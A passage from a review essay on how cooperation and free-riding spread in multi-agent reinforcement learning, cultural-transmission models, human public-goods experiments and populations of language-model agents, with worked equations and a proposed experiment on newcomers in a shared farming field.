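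Barbosa and colleagues found more cooperation with slow learning and patient agents, while Mintz and Fu found more with fast learning and impatient ones. One difference between the studies is that Mintz and Fu's agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not base their actions on what the others had done.

### Failed discovery without a dilemma

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of failed discovery. In the game Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, and every agent benefits when others later eat green ones.

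Agents that started as a group of five ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, although Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent would generally have done better by eating green ones. The agents did not learn this because the benefit came many steps later and through the actions of others.

The researchers then started with a single agent and added the others one at a time. A lone agent gets the full 2 from a green mushroom, so the advantage of eating it is obvious. Agents trained this way still ate more green mushrooms once the group reached five. The farming population that grew by inheritance may have benefited from starting small in the same way.

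Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, also separated the effects of learning from those of incentives. They gave each of 2,500 Q-learners on a grid between 1 and 12 neighbours. Each learner played a Prisoner's Dilemma with all its neighbours and received the average payoff. Defecting always earned exactly 0.1 more in the current round, so the immediate temptation did not change with the number of neighbours. Cooperation still peaked at three neighbours and then declined. With twelve neighbours, agents typically cooperated for a single round before defecting again. These agents switched actions in 14% of rounds, although deliberate exploration accounted for only about 1%, and never formed a stable policy.

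More neighbours also means more disturbance from exploration. If every agent acts at random in 1% of rounds, an agent in a group of 4 faces at least one random action by another agent in 3% of rounds, rising to 47% in a group of 64. The number of agents that affect each other's rewards matters, and the total population may matter much less. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that shared one policy cooperated less as exploration increased, but the decline was similar on grids of 30 × 30, 40 × 40 and 50 × 50 cells.

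Comparisons between group sizes can also mislead if the larger groups get less training. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports cooperation of 73% among 10 agents, 40% among 30 and 34% among 60 after the same number of training steps. Episodes were six times as long for 60 agents as for 10, so that each pair met equally often, and the larger population probably completed far fewer episodes. The paper suggests another cause, that news of an agent's reputation takes longer to reach everyone in a larger population.

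### Starting the work and finishing it

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which agents have trouble both starting and completing a shared project. The 24 agents live among 685 berry plants of five colours. Berries ripen faster when more plants have the same colour, so everyone eats more if one colour takes over. Any agent can recolour an unripe plant, but this takes time that it could spend eating. Most agents also have a favourite colour, whose berries give them a reward of 2 instead of 1.

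If all the plants had the same colour from the start, agents reached the highest possible harvest and did not change the colours. When the five colours were equally common and all 24 agents had the same favourite, they replanted until about 58% of the plants had one colour and then stopped. Everyone would have gained from more replanting, but each agent did better by harvesting and leaving the replanting to others. Köster and colleagues call this the free-rider problem.

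A start-up problem arose when four groups of six agents had different favourites. The groups planted over each other's work, and the harvest was lower still. At this stage an agent's effort may be wasted, whereas the free-rider problem arises when the others have already done most of the work.

Köster and colleagues then varied how many of the 24 agents shared the most popular favourite colour. When this group was small, agents did almost no planting toward a common colour. When it was larger, they could reach the 58% level, though some runs still failed. Cooperation became easier as the group grew because more agents wanted the same result, while the total number sharing the berries stayed at 24.

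The halt at 58% could have more than one cause. As berries ripen faster, an agent that stops to plant gives up more food, so the incentive to plant may weaken. One plant in 685 also changes the ripening rate very little, so agents may not have noticed the benefit. The runs that began with a single colour don't distinguish between these explanations, because keeping that colour took no work, whereas a farmed field needs constant weeding.

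### When contributors turn to cheating

In the public goods game, an agent loses the same amount by contributing whatever the others do, so one agent's free-riding does not make free-riding more attractive to the rest. If agents learn only from their own rewards, they can't see that the free-rider earns more, so each must discover free-riding for itself. In a shared crop field, however, a free-rider that eats the crop before it seeds reduces what the others gain from the next round of weeding. This gives them a reason to stop working, so free-riding can spread without imitation.

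Willis and colleagues saw a similar result in another game, Commons Harvest, where agents eat apples that grow in six patches. The more apples a patch has left, the faster it regrows, but if the agents eat the last one, it doesn't regrow for the rest of the episode. The researchers again started with one agent and added others up to seven, training for 9,000 episodes at each stage. Each agent had its own network, trained with PPO.

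All five runs kept a good harvest with two to four agents, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. Agents that took more than their share did better at first, but eventually every agent did the same, and they ate all the apples early in the episode. The smaller groups had already learned restraint, so the collapse was not caused by a failure to discover it.

Incentives explain why restraint broke down. An agent that eats an apple gets all of it, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, and each agent's part of that loss shrinks as the group grows. Willis and colleagues also mixed fixed greedy and restrained policies in groups of seven, and found that an agent always got more reward from the greedy policy. When they let each agent keep only 29% of its reward and divided the rest equally among the other six, the harvest recovered. The agents could evidently learn restraint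 in a group of seven when it increased their own reward. In Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards did not help, as expected, since incentives were not the obstacle there.

The number of patches in Commons Harvest appears to have stayed the same as the group grew, so each new agent also added to the demand for apples. This makes it unclear how much of the result comes from group size itself. The published averages also don't show whether one agent began harvesting greedily first and others followed, or whether all the agents changed together.

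Cooperation can survive in larger groups. In Clean Up, apples grow only while some agents keep a river clean, and at least two have to clean at once to reduce the pollution. Willis and colleagues gave the agents a policy that could already clean, and scaled the growth of apples and pollution to the number of agents. Total reward then rose steadily with group size, up to seven agents. In a recording of the full group, three agents cleaned at the start, left to harvest when apples appeared, and returned to cleaning once the apples stopped growing.

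*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports the opposite trend in the same game for agents that dislike unequal rewards. Their harvest fell from 820 apples with three agents to 345 with seven. The paper points out that in a larger group, such agents have more agents they can fall behind, a difficulty purely selfish agents don't have.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish the three explanations by placing one untrained agent among contributors that can already farm, and repeating this with groups of different sizes.

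As in the test with 32 copies suggested earlier, researchers would start from four trained farmers, but copy them into groups of, say, 3, 7, 15 and 31 contributors. The field should grow with the group so that the land per agent stays the same. At first the contributors' policies would stay fixed, and only the newcomer would learn.

After training, the researchers would rerun the same group with a copy of a contributor in the newcomer's place and compare the two rewards.

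| What the newcomer learns to do | Its reward compared with the contributor's | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Work and harvest | About the same | Work pays, and a beginner can discover it |
| Harvest without working | Higher | Cheating pays at this group size |
| Harvest without working | Lower | Work pays, but the newcomer failed to discover it |

If the b/c threshold explains the limit, newcomers should contribute in small groups and earn more by free-riding in large ones. If the problem is that newcomers fail to discover that contributing pays, those in large groups should stop contributing even though they would earn more by continuing. The researchers should also repeat the test with fewer contributors around the newcomer, because one more worker may add little to a field that many others already tend.

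Next, the contributors would start learning again, and a second group of the same size, made up only of contributors, would learn for just as long. If work declined only in the group with a cheating newcomer, that would be direct evidence of invasion. If it declined in both groups, the contributors would be discovering cheating by themselves. If it held up in both, the difficulty would lie in getting cooperation started.

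All of this requires separate records of what each agent does and eats. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), a set of environments that includes a version of Clean Up, measures how widely a group shares its cleaning with

1 / Σ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the cleaning. If five agents clean equally, the result is 5, and if one does everything, it is 1. Shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, with two agents idle, give about 2.3. The measure ignores the total, so five agents that each clean a single tile also score 5. On a farm it would have to cover watering, weeding and planting together, since an agent that never fetches water may be doing most of the weeding.

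## The case that inheritance and copying protect cooperation

Hamon and colleagues report no experiment that directly shows whether inheritance keeps cheaters out of their field. The case that it does has to draw on how inheritance works and on what happens in other populations whose members learn from one another.

The strongest version of this case is that inheritance and copying can protect cooperation even though cheating may benefit the cheater. A newcomer that inherits a working policy starts as a contributor, so a cheater appears only when some agent changes its policy, not every time an untrained agent joins. A productive field also feeds more agents, who continue the work. If agents tend to copy what most others do, a rare cheater will have few imitators even when it earns more than the contributors. This advantage for the majority requires agents to observe many others, so it is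 absent when each agent copies a single parent, as in the farming simulation.

### Skills that are hard to rediscover

Hamon and colleagues point out that a skill with as many steps as farming is hard to discover alone. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of steps. If a beginner has a one in ten chance of finding each of five steps, and only the full sequence is rewarded, it succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts. If each step also lowers the agent's reward, reinforcement learning makes the agent less likely to try it again.

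A DeepMind team studied a task of this kind in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). Agents moved through a simulated landscape and earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order. A random guess at the order is right one time in three with four spheres, but only one time in 60 with six. The team trained agents alongside an expert that sometimes disappeared. The agents could then follow a human through landscapes they had never seen, and repeat the route after the human had left. Their networks did not change during these tests, so they picked up the route by watching and remembering.

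Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, extended this from one expert and one pupil to a chain of generations. In one version, each new agent starts with a random network and trains in an environment that also contains the best agent of the previous generation. The new agent can always see the older one at first, but the chance of seeing it falls steadily to zero, so the new agent has to learn to do the task without it. The new agent is rewarded only for doing the task, not for imitating.

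In one task, agents predicted the digits of a hidden sequence, with a reward of 1 for each correct digit and −1 for each wrong one. After one round of transmission, agents did better than a single agent that had trained for as long as five generations combined. The lone agent had settled too early on a mediocre policy. Resetting part of its network helped, and combining resets with transmission helped more.

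But agents can copy too much. In another version, Cook and colleagues kept the networks fixed after training, and agents adapted to each new sequence using only their memory. Agents trained with nearly perfect demonstrators improved less over the generations than those whose demonstrators made some mistakes. Cook and colleagues think the agents with nearly perfect demonstrators relied too much on copying and explored too little.

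This is good evidence that transmission preserves and improves skills, but it isn't evidence about cheating. Each learner had its own copy of the environment, where the older agent served only as a demonstrator. There was no shared harvest, so no learner could take rewards that another had worked for. Cook and colleagues leave other reward structures to future work. If agents shared a harvest, the procedure might even help cheaters, because it picks the agent with the highest reward as the demonstrator, and the next generation would learn from that agent even if it harvested without working.

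### Populations that grow with reward

The link between food and population is older than the farming simulation. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method around it, named after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers create many copies of one environment, called islands, and divide the agents into species. All members of a species share one policy network. In one experiment, 960 agents belonged to four species and lived on 60 islands.
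2. For each species, the algorithm keeps a list of probabilities, one per island, and uses it to place the members at random.
3. The agents play an episode, and the algorithm works out the average reward of each species on each island.
4. The experience of all members, wherever they lived, trains the species' network.
5. The algorithm raises a species' probability for islands where it earned more than its overall average, and lowers it for the others.

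Each island i has a weight wᵢ, and a larger weight means a higher probability μᵢ. Apart from an extra term that keeps some agents on poorer islands, the weight changes after each episode by

Δwᵢ = r μᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)

where φᵢ is the species' average reward on that island, φ̄ is its average across all islands, and r sets the speed. Suppose 240 agents of one species are split evenly between two islands, and earn 6 each on one and 4 each on the other. With r = 0.1, the weights change by +0.05 and −0.05, and the next episode places about 126 agents on the better island and 114 on the other. Leibo and colleagues used a much smaller r, so their populations shifted more slowly. The total number of agents never changes, which makes the process closer to migration than to birth and death.

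The researchers tested the method in two games. In Clamity, agents swim until they choose to settle, then stay in place as clams and filter food. The best places are more than ten steps away, but settling immediately is a local optimum because an episode lasts 250 steps and each step spent swimming is one less step of food. Agents that trained alone never escaped this local optimum, and a reward for curiosity did not reliably help. On crowded islands, clams that touched each other got no food, so agents swam further to find room and came across the better places. They still went there when tested alone.

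In the other game, Allelopathy, two kinds of shrub suppress each other's growth, and an agent earns more if it keeps eating the same kind. Eating one kind therefore helps the agents that eat the other. Four species earned more than a single species whose one network had to learn both roles.

These games tested exploration and division of labour, not resistance to cheaters. One version of Allelopathy comes closer to testing resistance, because one shrub gave rewards of up to 250 and the other up to 8, so every agent would rather leave the poorer shrub to someone else. Leibo and colleagues call this version a social dilemma, but they compared total rewards and population sizes, and did not introduce a species that lived off the others. Such a species would have grown wherever its rewards were high, just as a productive one would. The shared network offers some protection, since one member cannot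 learn to cheat without changing the policy of its whole species. The farming agents lack this protection because they have separate networks.

Growth also leaves the mix of contributors and cheaters unchanged if both reproduce equally well. Suppose a field has eight contributors and two cheaters, and food is so plentiful that every agent produces one copy. The population doubles to 16 contributors and four cheaters, and the harvest probably grows, but cheaters still make up 20%. If 2% of contributors also learn to cheat in each episode and no cheater changes back, the share of contributors falls from 80% to 29% in 50 episodes, however fast the population grows.

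Inheritance can stop this decline only if cheaters reproduce less than contributors or die more often. Inheritance could slow the decline if agents that start as skilled farmers are less likely to learn to cheat than beginners. This is plausible because a skilled farmer already earns a good reward and has less reason to change. Hamon and colleagues did not measure how often either kind of agent turned to cheating.

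### Copying the majority

Conformist transmission is a tendency to copy the most common behaviour at a rate higher than its share of the population. If 90% of agents contribute and each newcomer copies one at random, about 90% of newcomers will contribute, but if the newcomers are conformists, more than 90% will.

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, combine this tendency with payoff-biased copying in one rule:

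Δp = p(1 − p) [(1 − α)D + α(2p − 1)]

Here p is the share of contributors and Δp is its change after one round of copying. D is the payoff of contributors minus that of cheaters, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The strength of conformity, α, ranges from 0, where agents respond only to payoffs, to 1, where they respond only to which behavior is more common. The conformity term, α(2p − 1), is positive when contributors are in the majority and negative when they are in the minority.

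Suppose cheating pays slightly better, so that D = −0.1, and α is 0.2. One round of copying then has these effects:

| Contributors before | Payoff term | Conformity term | Contributors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.08 | +0.16 | 90.7% |
| 70% | −0.08 | +0.08 | 70.0% |
| 60% | −0.08 | +0.04 | 59.0% |
| 10% | −0.08 | −0.16 | 7.8% |

Cheaters die out if they start below 30% of the population, even though they always earn more. Above 30%, they take over.

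Conformity can do this here only because contributing costs so little. Henrich and Boyd scale payoffs so that the cost of contributing is the largest possible payoff difference, which makes D equal to −1. When nearly everyone contributes, the bracket equals −(1 − α) + α, which is positive only if α is above 0.5. They consider such strong conformity very unlikely, because any common habit would then stay common however harmful it was, and no useful new practice could spread.

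Reinforcement learners may stop copying the majority if they can choose whom to copy. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) trained groups of 100 agents to search for good solutions to a puzzle with many local optima. Each agent saw the solutions of three neighbours, what those neighbours earned and how common each solution was. Agents first learned to copy the most common solution, but later switched to the best one. By the end of training, they copied a neighbour only if it earned more than they did, and otherwise searched at random.

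Copying the best solution did no harm in the puzzle because the puzzle was not a social dilemma. In a shared field, agents that copy whoever does best would copy a successful free-rider. Researchers who want conformity to protect cooperation on a farm would probably have to build it into the agents.

### How weak conformity can sustain punishment

Henrich and Boyd's main result is that a little conformity can keep cooperation stable if agents also punish cheaters. Punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, so an agent can also free-ride by contributing to the common product but leaving the punishment to others. When almost everyone contributes, though, there is hardly anyone to punish, and an agent that never punishes gains very little. Even a slight preference for common behaviour can outweigh this advantage.

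Suppose a punisher pays φ to take ρ from a cheater, and agents who mean to contribute fail to do so by mistake with probability e. The conformity needed to keep punishment common is then about

α > eφ/ρ

If mistakes happen 2% of the time, and punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the punished agent's by 3, α has to be only about 0.007. Contributing without punishment would require an α above 0.5.

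Agents can also punish those who fail to punish, then those who fail to punish non-punishers, and so on. In a group of N agents with mistake rate e, each further level multiplies the required conformity, α, by about Ne. In a group of ten with 2% mistakes, that factor is 0.2, so the second level needs an α of about 0.0013 and the third about 0.0003. At some level, any conformity at all is enough. Once agents punish reliably at that level, punishing at the level below is the better strategy, because agents who fail to do it are punished themselves. The same then holds for each lower level, down to the first. If cheaters then lose more from punishment than they save by not contributing, contributing is also the better strategy.

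The required conformity shrinks from level to level only when Ne is below 1, which with 2% mistakes means groups of fewer than 50. Reinforcement learners act at random to explore, which would have much the same effect as mistakes. With 5% random actions, groups would need fewer than 20 agents. Larger groups would have to rely on punishment at the first level, where the required conformity does not depend on group size and is only about 0.017 with the same costs.

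The main objection is that conformity protects a bad majority just as well. In the table above, conformity speeds up the decline of contributors once they are rare. If contributors start at 10% of the population, payoffs alone reduce them to 9.1% in one round, while payoffs and conformity together reduce them to 7.8%. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that a population in which nobody contributes or punishes is also stable. Their answer, which depends on having separate groups, is that some groups may reach the cooperative state by chance and earn more, and members of other groups then copy them.

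The objection matters for farming because agents in the simulation start by foraging. Conformists would copy the foragers and would be unlikely to copy an agent that began to water the ground. Conformity could help protect 32 agents that already farm, but it would make farming harder to establish.

### Strategies passed between language models

Agents built on language models can pass on a strategy as written text. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents, all running on the same model, played the donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round the agents paired up, and one member of each pair could give units to the other, who received twice the amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect the recipient to repay it directly. But donors saw how much the recipient had last given, and a little about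 the recipient's earlier partners.

After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote modified versions for themselves, and the process ran for ten generations. Free-riding could spread in this experiment because an agent that keeps its units while others give has a good chance of being among the richest.

The outcome depended on the model. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer over the generations in three of five runs, while GPT-4o agents gave less and less. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable improvement. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of initial cooperation, much as the conformist population in the earlier example needs 70% contributors,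 but five runs are too few to establish this.

It is also unclear whether selection caused the rise. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations could have drifted up or down just from how each model rewrites a strategy. Vallinder and Hughes note this possibility but ran no control for it.

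*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a control. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to populations of 20 agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a rewritten copy of a successful agent's instructions. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced. In the control, the researchers chose at random which agents to remove and whose instructions to copy.

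Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes, and fell from 37% to 10% in the one that charged for length. The agents received no feedback and did not know how the market paid them, so they could not have adapted deliberately. In the control, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise under selection. Rewriting alone may therefore have a large effect, and the same could be true in the donor game.

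The experiment had no shared product, so it did not test free-riding. It does show that inheritance can favour careful or careless work, depending on which earns more reward. By the same reasoning, inheritance would protect farming only where farmers leave more copies than cheaters.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found conditions under which exploitative strategies lose out. Four newer models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In populations of 12, copies of higher-scoring agents then gradually replaced the others until only one type was left. When the three types started in equal numbers, the aggressive type won between 2% and 27% of the time, depending on the model and the wording of the instructions, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

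This is better evidence that inheritance can suppress cheating, but the result probably depends on retaliation, which is easier between two players than in a large group. Protection was much weaker when the simulation reversed 10% of moves at random and eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive. The aggressive type then won 52% to 77% of the time, close to the 67% expected by chance.

Cooperation still varied by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four, whereas the company's earlier GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the donor game. Newer training may not be the only reason for the change, because the two studies used different games.

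In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, retaliation hurts the whole group. The 512 simulated users chose a model and either cooperative or selfish instructions by copying others, favoring those with higher payoffs. At the end, 40% of users had cooperative instructions when they played in groups of four, but only 11% did in groups of 64.

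## The case that copying the successful spreads free-riding

Agents that copy high earners tend to copy cheating, because a cheater earns more than any contributor in its group. The copier usually gains by switching, but the rest of its group bears most of the loss, since they now have less to share. They also have one more cheater to copy.

Copying can also spread cheating much faster than individual learning does. Suppose each agent in a group of 64 contributors learns alone and has a 1% chance per round of discovering that cheating earns more reward. After eight rounds, about 8% of the group cheats. If instead one agent already cheats, and every contributor looks at one random member per round and starts cheating if that member cheats, about 98% of the group cheats after eight rounds. Real copiers switch less readily, but one agent's discovery is still enough to spread cheating to the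 whole group.

### A model in which helping the group backfires

In *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping*, Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008) used a mathematical model to test whether dividing a population into groups protects contributors. It might, because members who learn from one another come to behave alike, so contributors mostly meet other contributors. They found that the answer depends on what makes a behaviour spread.

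Their population consists of infinitely many groups with N members each. A contributor pays a cost C and gives its groupmates a total benefit B, which they split equally. It gets nothing back from its own contribution. Each member's payoff is therefore

1 + B × (share of groupmates that contribute), minus C if it contributes itself.

In one version of the model, payoffs determine how many offspring a member has but don't affect whom members copy. In the other version, payoffs affect only whom members copy. In this version, a member picks someone to copy from its own group with probability 1 − m and from other groups with probability m. In both cases it favours high earners, so someone who earns 10% more than their group's average attracts 10% more copiers.

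If costs and benefits are small compared with the basic payoff of 1, contributing spreads through payoff-biased copying when

−C + BR − (1 − m)(B − C)Q > 0

R measures assortment and is 0 if groupmates are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always behave the same. Q is the same measure for a member and someone drawn at random from its group, who may be the member itself. BR is the help that a contributor receives from groupmates who also contribute. The last term is the competition that contributors create for themselves by raising their groupmates' payoffs, which makes the contributors less likely to be copied.

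Copying within groups raises R, but it raises Q as well. Once Lehmann and colleagues work out both from the copying process, the condition becomes

C/B < −(1 − m) / [N(2 − m) − (1 − m)]

The right-hand side is negative whenever members do some of their copying within their own group. C/B is positive for any costly contribution that helps others, so contributing can never spread, however much it helps them.

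With groups of five and m = 0.1, R is 0.46 and Q is 0.57. If contributing costs 1 and gives 3 (in hundredths of the basic payoff, say), the left-hand side of the first condition is −0.64. If it gives 10, the left-hand side falls to −1.00, so the more valuable contribution disappears faster. Harming the group can spread even at a cost to the agent that does it. With these settings, an agent that pays 1 to destroy 10 of its groupmates' earnings gains copiers because it looks better beside poorer neighbours.

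Births work differently from copying because offspring that move away leave more room at home. When someone in another group copies a behaviour, it also remains in its original group, so competition there doesn't ease. When payoffs affect births and nobody copies, the benefit cancels out of the condition and the result is −0.54 in both examples. Contributing still declines, but a larger benefit doesn't make it decline faster.

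Two changes to the model soften or reverse the result. If members update their behaviour one at a time instead of all at once, the benefit cancels under copying too, and costly harm no longer spreads. In the version with births, contributing can succeed in groups of any size if most members copy the same leader regardless of payoffs. When 90% of members do so and 10% of the young move between groups, contributing spreads as long as it costs less than about 45% of the benefit it gives. Lehmann and colleagues therefore show that cooperation suffers when members choose whom to copy by payoff, not that social learning in general harms it. Policy inheritance in the farming simulation is closer to the version with births, because an agent's reward in the simulation determines whether it reproduces.

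### People who watch the successful

The model assumes payoff-biased copying, but people may not learn this way. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015) studied how people learn by having 200 participants, mostly students, play several games in groups of five. Each game lasted 20 rounds and offered a choice between two options, described as crops to plant on a farm. Before each choice, participants could pay a small fee to see up to four pieces of information about their groupmates.

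Most participants looked either at what all four groupmates had done in the previous round or at what two groupmates had done and earned. Of the 145 participants who asked for information in all three social games, 69 always leaned toward the first option and 23 toward the second.

A month later, the researchers sorted 160 of the same people into 32 new groups according to this habit. Sixteen groups were made up of people who watched which behaviour was common, eight of people who watched which behaviour was successful, and eight were mixed. In a social dilemma, now presented as an investment choice, the groups that watched success cooperated significantly less (p = 0.013) and earned less than the groups that watched common behaviour.

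In the first round, before anyone had information to act on, the two types cooperated at similar rates: 36% of those who watched common behaviour and 35% of those who watched success. The gap emerged later because people who saw that others had earned more with the opposite choice tended to switch to it, whether that meant cheating or cooperating. Random noise in the payoffs sometimes made cooperation look better, but cheating earned more on average, so these switches favoured cheating.

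Among people who watched common behaviour, those who had just cooperated were more likely to continue if more of their groupmates had cooperated. Those who had just cheated went back to cooperating 35% of the time, however many cooperators they saw. In Henrich and Boyd's model of conformity, by contrast, a cheater's chance of switching depends on how common contributors are. Cooperation in these groups stayed at an intermediate level.

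Van den Berg and colleagues put simplified versions of these habits into a simulation, which reproduced the difference between the groups. In the simulation, as in the experiment, people looked at others before only 36% of their decisions. When they did not look, cooperators cooperated again 63% of the time and cheaters switched to cooperating 16% of the time. If nobody ever looked at others, those two rates would keep cooperation at about 30%.

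The researchers sorted people by habit but could not assign the habits at random, so the two types may have differed in other ways too. No group played without information about others, so the comparison does not show whether watching success lowers cooperation or watching common behaviour raises it.

In *Social learning and the demise of costly cooperation in humans*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2017) ran a public goods game in which participants could contribute between 0 and 20 units of money per round. They gave 288 people no information about others, and smaller sets of 24 or 48 people different kinds of information, such as how successful players had behaved.

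Information about others never increased cooperation and usually reduced it. Cooperation was lowest when people could see how successful players behaved. In every treatment with information, the median contribution had fallen below 3 units by the final round, and in five of the eight social learning treatments it was zero. Participants preferred copying successful players, who contributed less, to copying common behavior.

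People who couldn't see their groupmates' contributions still tended to contribute more in the next round if they had contributed less than their groupmates. Someone who gives 2 units out of 20 can cut their contribution by only 2 but can raise it by 18, so even random changes will on average bring them closer to the group. A researcher who looked only at these changes could mistake them for copying the majority. A similar effect may partly explain why cheaters in the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues returned to cooperation at the same rate whatever they saw.

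*Social learning strategies and cooperative behaviour* also found, in an online experiment, that contributions were more consistent with payoff-biased copying than with conformity or copying high-status people. It found some evidence that seeing others' cooperation lowered contributions.

These habits vary between societies, however. *Societal background influences social learning in cooperative decision making* compared British and Chinese participants and found that the Chinese were more inclined to copy behaviour that had earned others more, while the British tended to cooperate only if enough of their peers did. A result from one Dutch university may therefore not hold elsewhere, and there is no single human way of learning from others to build into artificial agents.

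A defender of conformity could argue that people copy the majority more often outside the laboratory, where others' earnings are harder to see. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a review of this debate, doubts that people copy with so little regard for their own payoffs, arguing that more selective learners would probably replace those who did so eventually. Ha and Jeong's agents likewise stopped copying the most common solution during training.

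### Cooperation also declines without copying

Contributions usually fall over the course of a repeated public goods game, but copying is only one possible cause. *The stability of conditional cooperation* describes two older explanations, neither of which requires people to imitate high earners. According to the learning hypothesis, people are mostly self-interested but need time to understand the game. According to the conditional cooperation hypothesis, people are willing to contribute if others do, and cut back when others contribute less than they expected.

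*Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* compared the two hypotheses using data from 237 published public goods games. The rate at which contributions fell was best explained by people starting out uncertain or mistaken and learning from their own payoffs. Most experiments show participants their own earnings and their groupmates' decisions together, which makes it hard to tell which they are reacting to. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants and again concluded that self-interested learning mattered more.

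Both explanations may also miss what happens over longer periods. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed borrowers in Sierra Leone for five years. They borrowed in groups, and if a group failed to repay in full, all its members lost access to future credit. Sabin and colleagues traced much of the long-term decline in cooperation to departures from rational behaviour that varied over time, rather than to people learning what served them best.

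Copying successful cheaters is therefore one way cooperation can fall, and the experiments with an uninformed group show that it can add to a decline that would happen without it. Reinforcement learning agents would keep learning from their own rewards even if they also copied others. If their work declined, researchers would have to turn off copying to find out how much of the decline it had caused.

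### Language-model strategies and 512 users

In Willis and colleagues' simulation, each of the 512 users who copied one another's choice of model and instruction had an AI assistant play for them. Willis and colleagues asked each model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, which the assistant ran instead of using a language model to make a new decision in every round. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, at low reasoning effort to limit costs. Half of the requests were for a Collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half were for a Selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The models produced 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game, for a total of 9,216 programs.

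A program could react to how many others had cooperated, but not to which ones. A typical Collective strategy from Claude for the public goods game contributes in the first round and keeps contributing as long as at least half of the others do. If fewer do, it contributes only some of the time. A typical Selfish strategy from the same model keeps its endowment in the first two rounds and the last one, and sometimes contributes in between.

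The strategies played the public goods game and the common-pool game described earlier, and a collective risk game. In the collective risk game, each player contributes 1 or keeps it, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. Contributions beyond that threshold are wasted. Every game lasted 20 rounds.

Each generation of the copying simulation had four steps:

1. The 512 users joined random groups of 4 or 64, depending on the experiment, until everyone had played four games.
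2. Each user picked another user at random, compared total earnings and decided whether to copy that user's model and instruction.
3. With a probability of 0.25% each, the model and the instruction changed at random.
4. Users whose model or instruction had changed received a new strategy, drawn from those written for that combination.

In the second step, user i copies user j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)])

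where πᵢ and πⱼ are the two users' earnings on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier. The selection strength, β, determines how much the difference in earnings matters. At β = 0 users copy half the time whatever the earnings, and at very high β they almost always copy someone who earned more and almost never someone who earned less.

If one assistant always contributes and another always cheats in the same 64-player public goods games, the cheater earns 1 more per round, or 0.34 on the rescaled range. At β = 1, the contributor's user copies the cheater's with probability 0.58, while the cheater's user would copy the contributor's with probability 0.42. These probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20 at β = 4, and 0.52 and 0.48 at β = 0.25, though even a small bias adds up over many generations.

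Willis and colleagues ran each simulation for 2,000 generations, repeated it 100 times and averaged the results from the last 100 generations. They measured welfare efficiency, which is 0% when the group earns the lowest total possible in the game and 100% when it earns the highest.

| Game | Group size | Collective users (β = 1) | Welfare, β = 0.25 | Welfare, β = 1 | Welfare, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
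| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 24% | 15% | 8% |

Larger groups did much worse at every selection strength. The 23% in the collective risk game is no better an outcome than the 4% in the public goods game, because 64 players who all keep their endowment would score about 24% in the collective risk game. They would score above zero because the lowest possible total comes from a group that makes 31 contributions, one short of the threshold, and wastes them all.

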